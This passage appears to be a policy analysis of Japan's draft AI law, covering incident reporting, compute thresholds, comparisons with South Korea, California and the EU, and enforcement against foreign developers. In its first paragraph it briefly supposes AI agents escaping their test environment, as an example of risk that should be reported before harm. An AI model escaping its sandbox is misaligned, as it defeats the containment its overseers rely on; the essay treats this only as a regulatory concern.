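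The request to avoid duplicate procedures is reasonable, and officials included it in their draft. Limiting reports to actual damage would defeat much of their purpose. If a developer discovers that its agents can get out of their test environment, the government needs to know before any harm occurs. Officials seem to have recognized this, since the outline covers a concrete risk of serious harm as well as harm itself.

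Google did better in the argument over timing, because the outline does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. The duties apply to services, and the state acts when it finds fault with them. Supporters of growth can reasonably say that this is still light regulation, while people mainly worried about a model that could help kill thousands can reasonably object that the rules apply only after the model is released.

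One member of the working group warned that companies will hold back if they can't tell whether a law applies to them. This objection is less familiar than the fear that penalties would make Japanese firms timid, which officials have answered by promising predictability and clear standards. But the outline they published omits the numerical threshold that would show which developers the law covers. Until officials choose one, a small Japanese developer has more reason to be nervous than OpenAI, which can safely assume it will be covered.

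Computing power is the obvious way to decide which models a law should cover, but other countries have already found that it has limits. California and other American states set their threshold at 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's. Members of the working group shared the earlier study group's doubts about such thresholds and wanted officials to also measure what models can do.

South Korea's AI law also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the science ministry has said that in practice no Korean company reaches it. Two months after the law took effect, the ministry was already considering a test based on actual risk, according to ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법* (2026). Testing what models can do would be better than a compute threshold in Japan too, but J-AISI, which may also carry out technical investigations under Japan's new law, is short of people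 who can run such tests.

### Reaching a developer in California

Members of the working group worried from the start that Japanese companies would carry the burden alone if the state couldn't enforce the rules abroad. Officials responded in writing that a foreign service should "naturally" (当然に) be covered if people in Japan use it to a certain extent.

This is easiest to enforce against the companies that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic have subsidiaries in Japan, and both sent representatives to the hearing, so officials know where to deliver an order. Both also want Japanese customers. The reported maximum fine of 100 million yen would not trouble either company. It is less than two-thirds of the $1 million that California can seek from a developer, and a small fraction of the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. A large company would obey mainly to avoid becoming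 known for defying the Japanese government. The 2025 act relied on the same pressure, but without a formal order behind it.

That may be enough for reporting. American developers will have to prepare incident reports for US states anyway, within 72 hours under laws due to take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027, and usually within 15 days in California. If Japan accepts much the same report in much the same time, a company has little to gain by refusing to send it to Tokyo, and Japan would routinely receive information it once had to request as a favour. This is the strongest practical argument for the interoperable rules that industry wants, and officials have promised to harmonise with other countries.

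Interoperability can go too far. Anthropic's subsidiary proposed that one evaluation and one report should satisfy every country, and that reports under the Hiroshima process should count towards the legal duty. The first idea would spare J-AISI work it can't yet do. The second would be a mistake unless the Hiroshima questionnaire changes, because a company can complete it without revealing any test results. Without that change, the law would only require companies to send what they already publish.

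Politics may limit enforcement more than law does, because the government also wants early access to American models. Officials choosing between a formal order and a friendly call will often choose the call. That could work well, because a provider may take the call more seriously if an order could follow. Infobae quotes no official promising more than Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister for digital policy, who said the government would request information and could in some cases impose indirect penalties on companies that ignored it.

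The hardest developer to reach by law is one that has no subsidiary or paying customers in Japan and wants neither. If it publishes a powerful model that people in Japan download and run on their own machines, there may be no service to regulate and nobody to receive an order. Google wanted the same safety standards for every company, whatever its size or country and whether or not its models are open. That would at least put such a developer under the law, but it wouldn't make the developer respond to the Japanese government, and people would already have copies of the model by the time the government contacted it.
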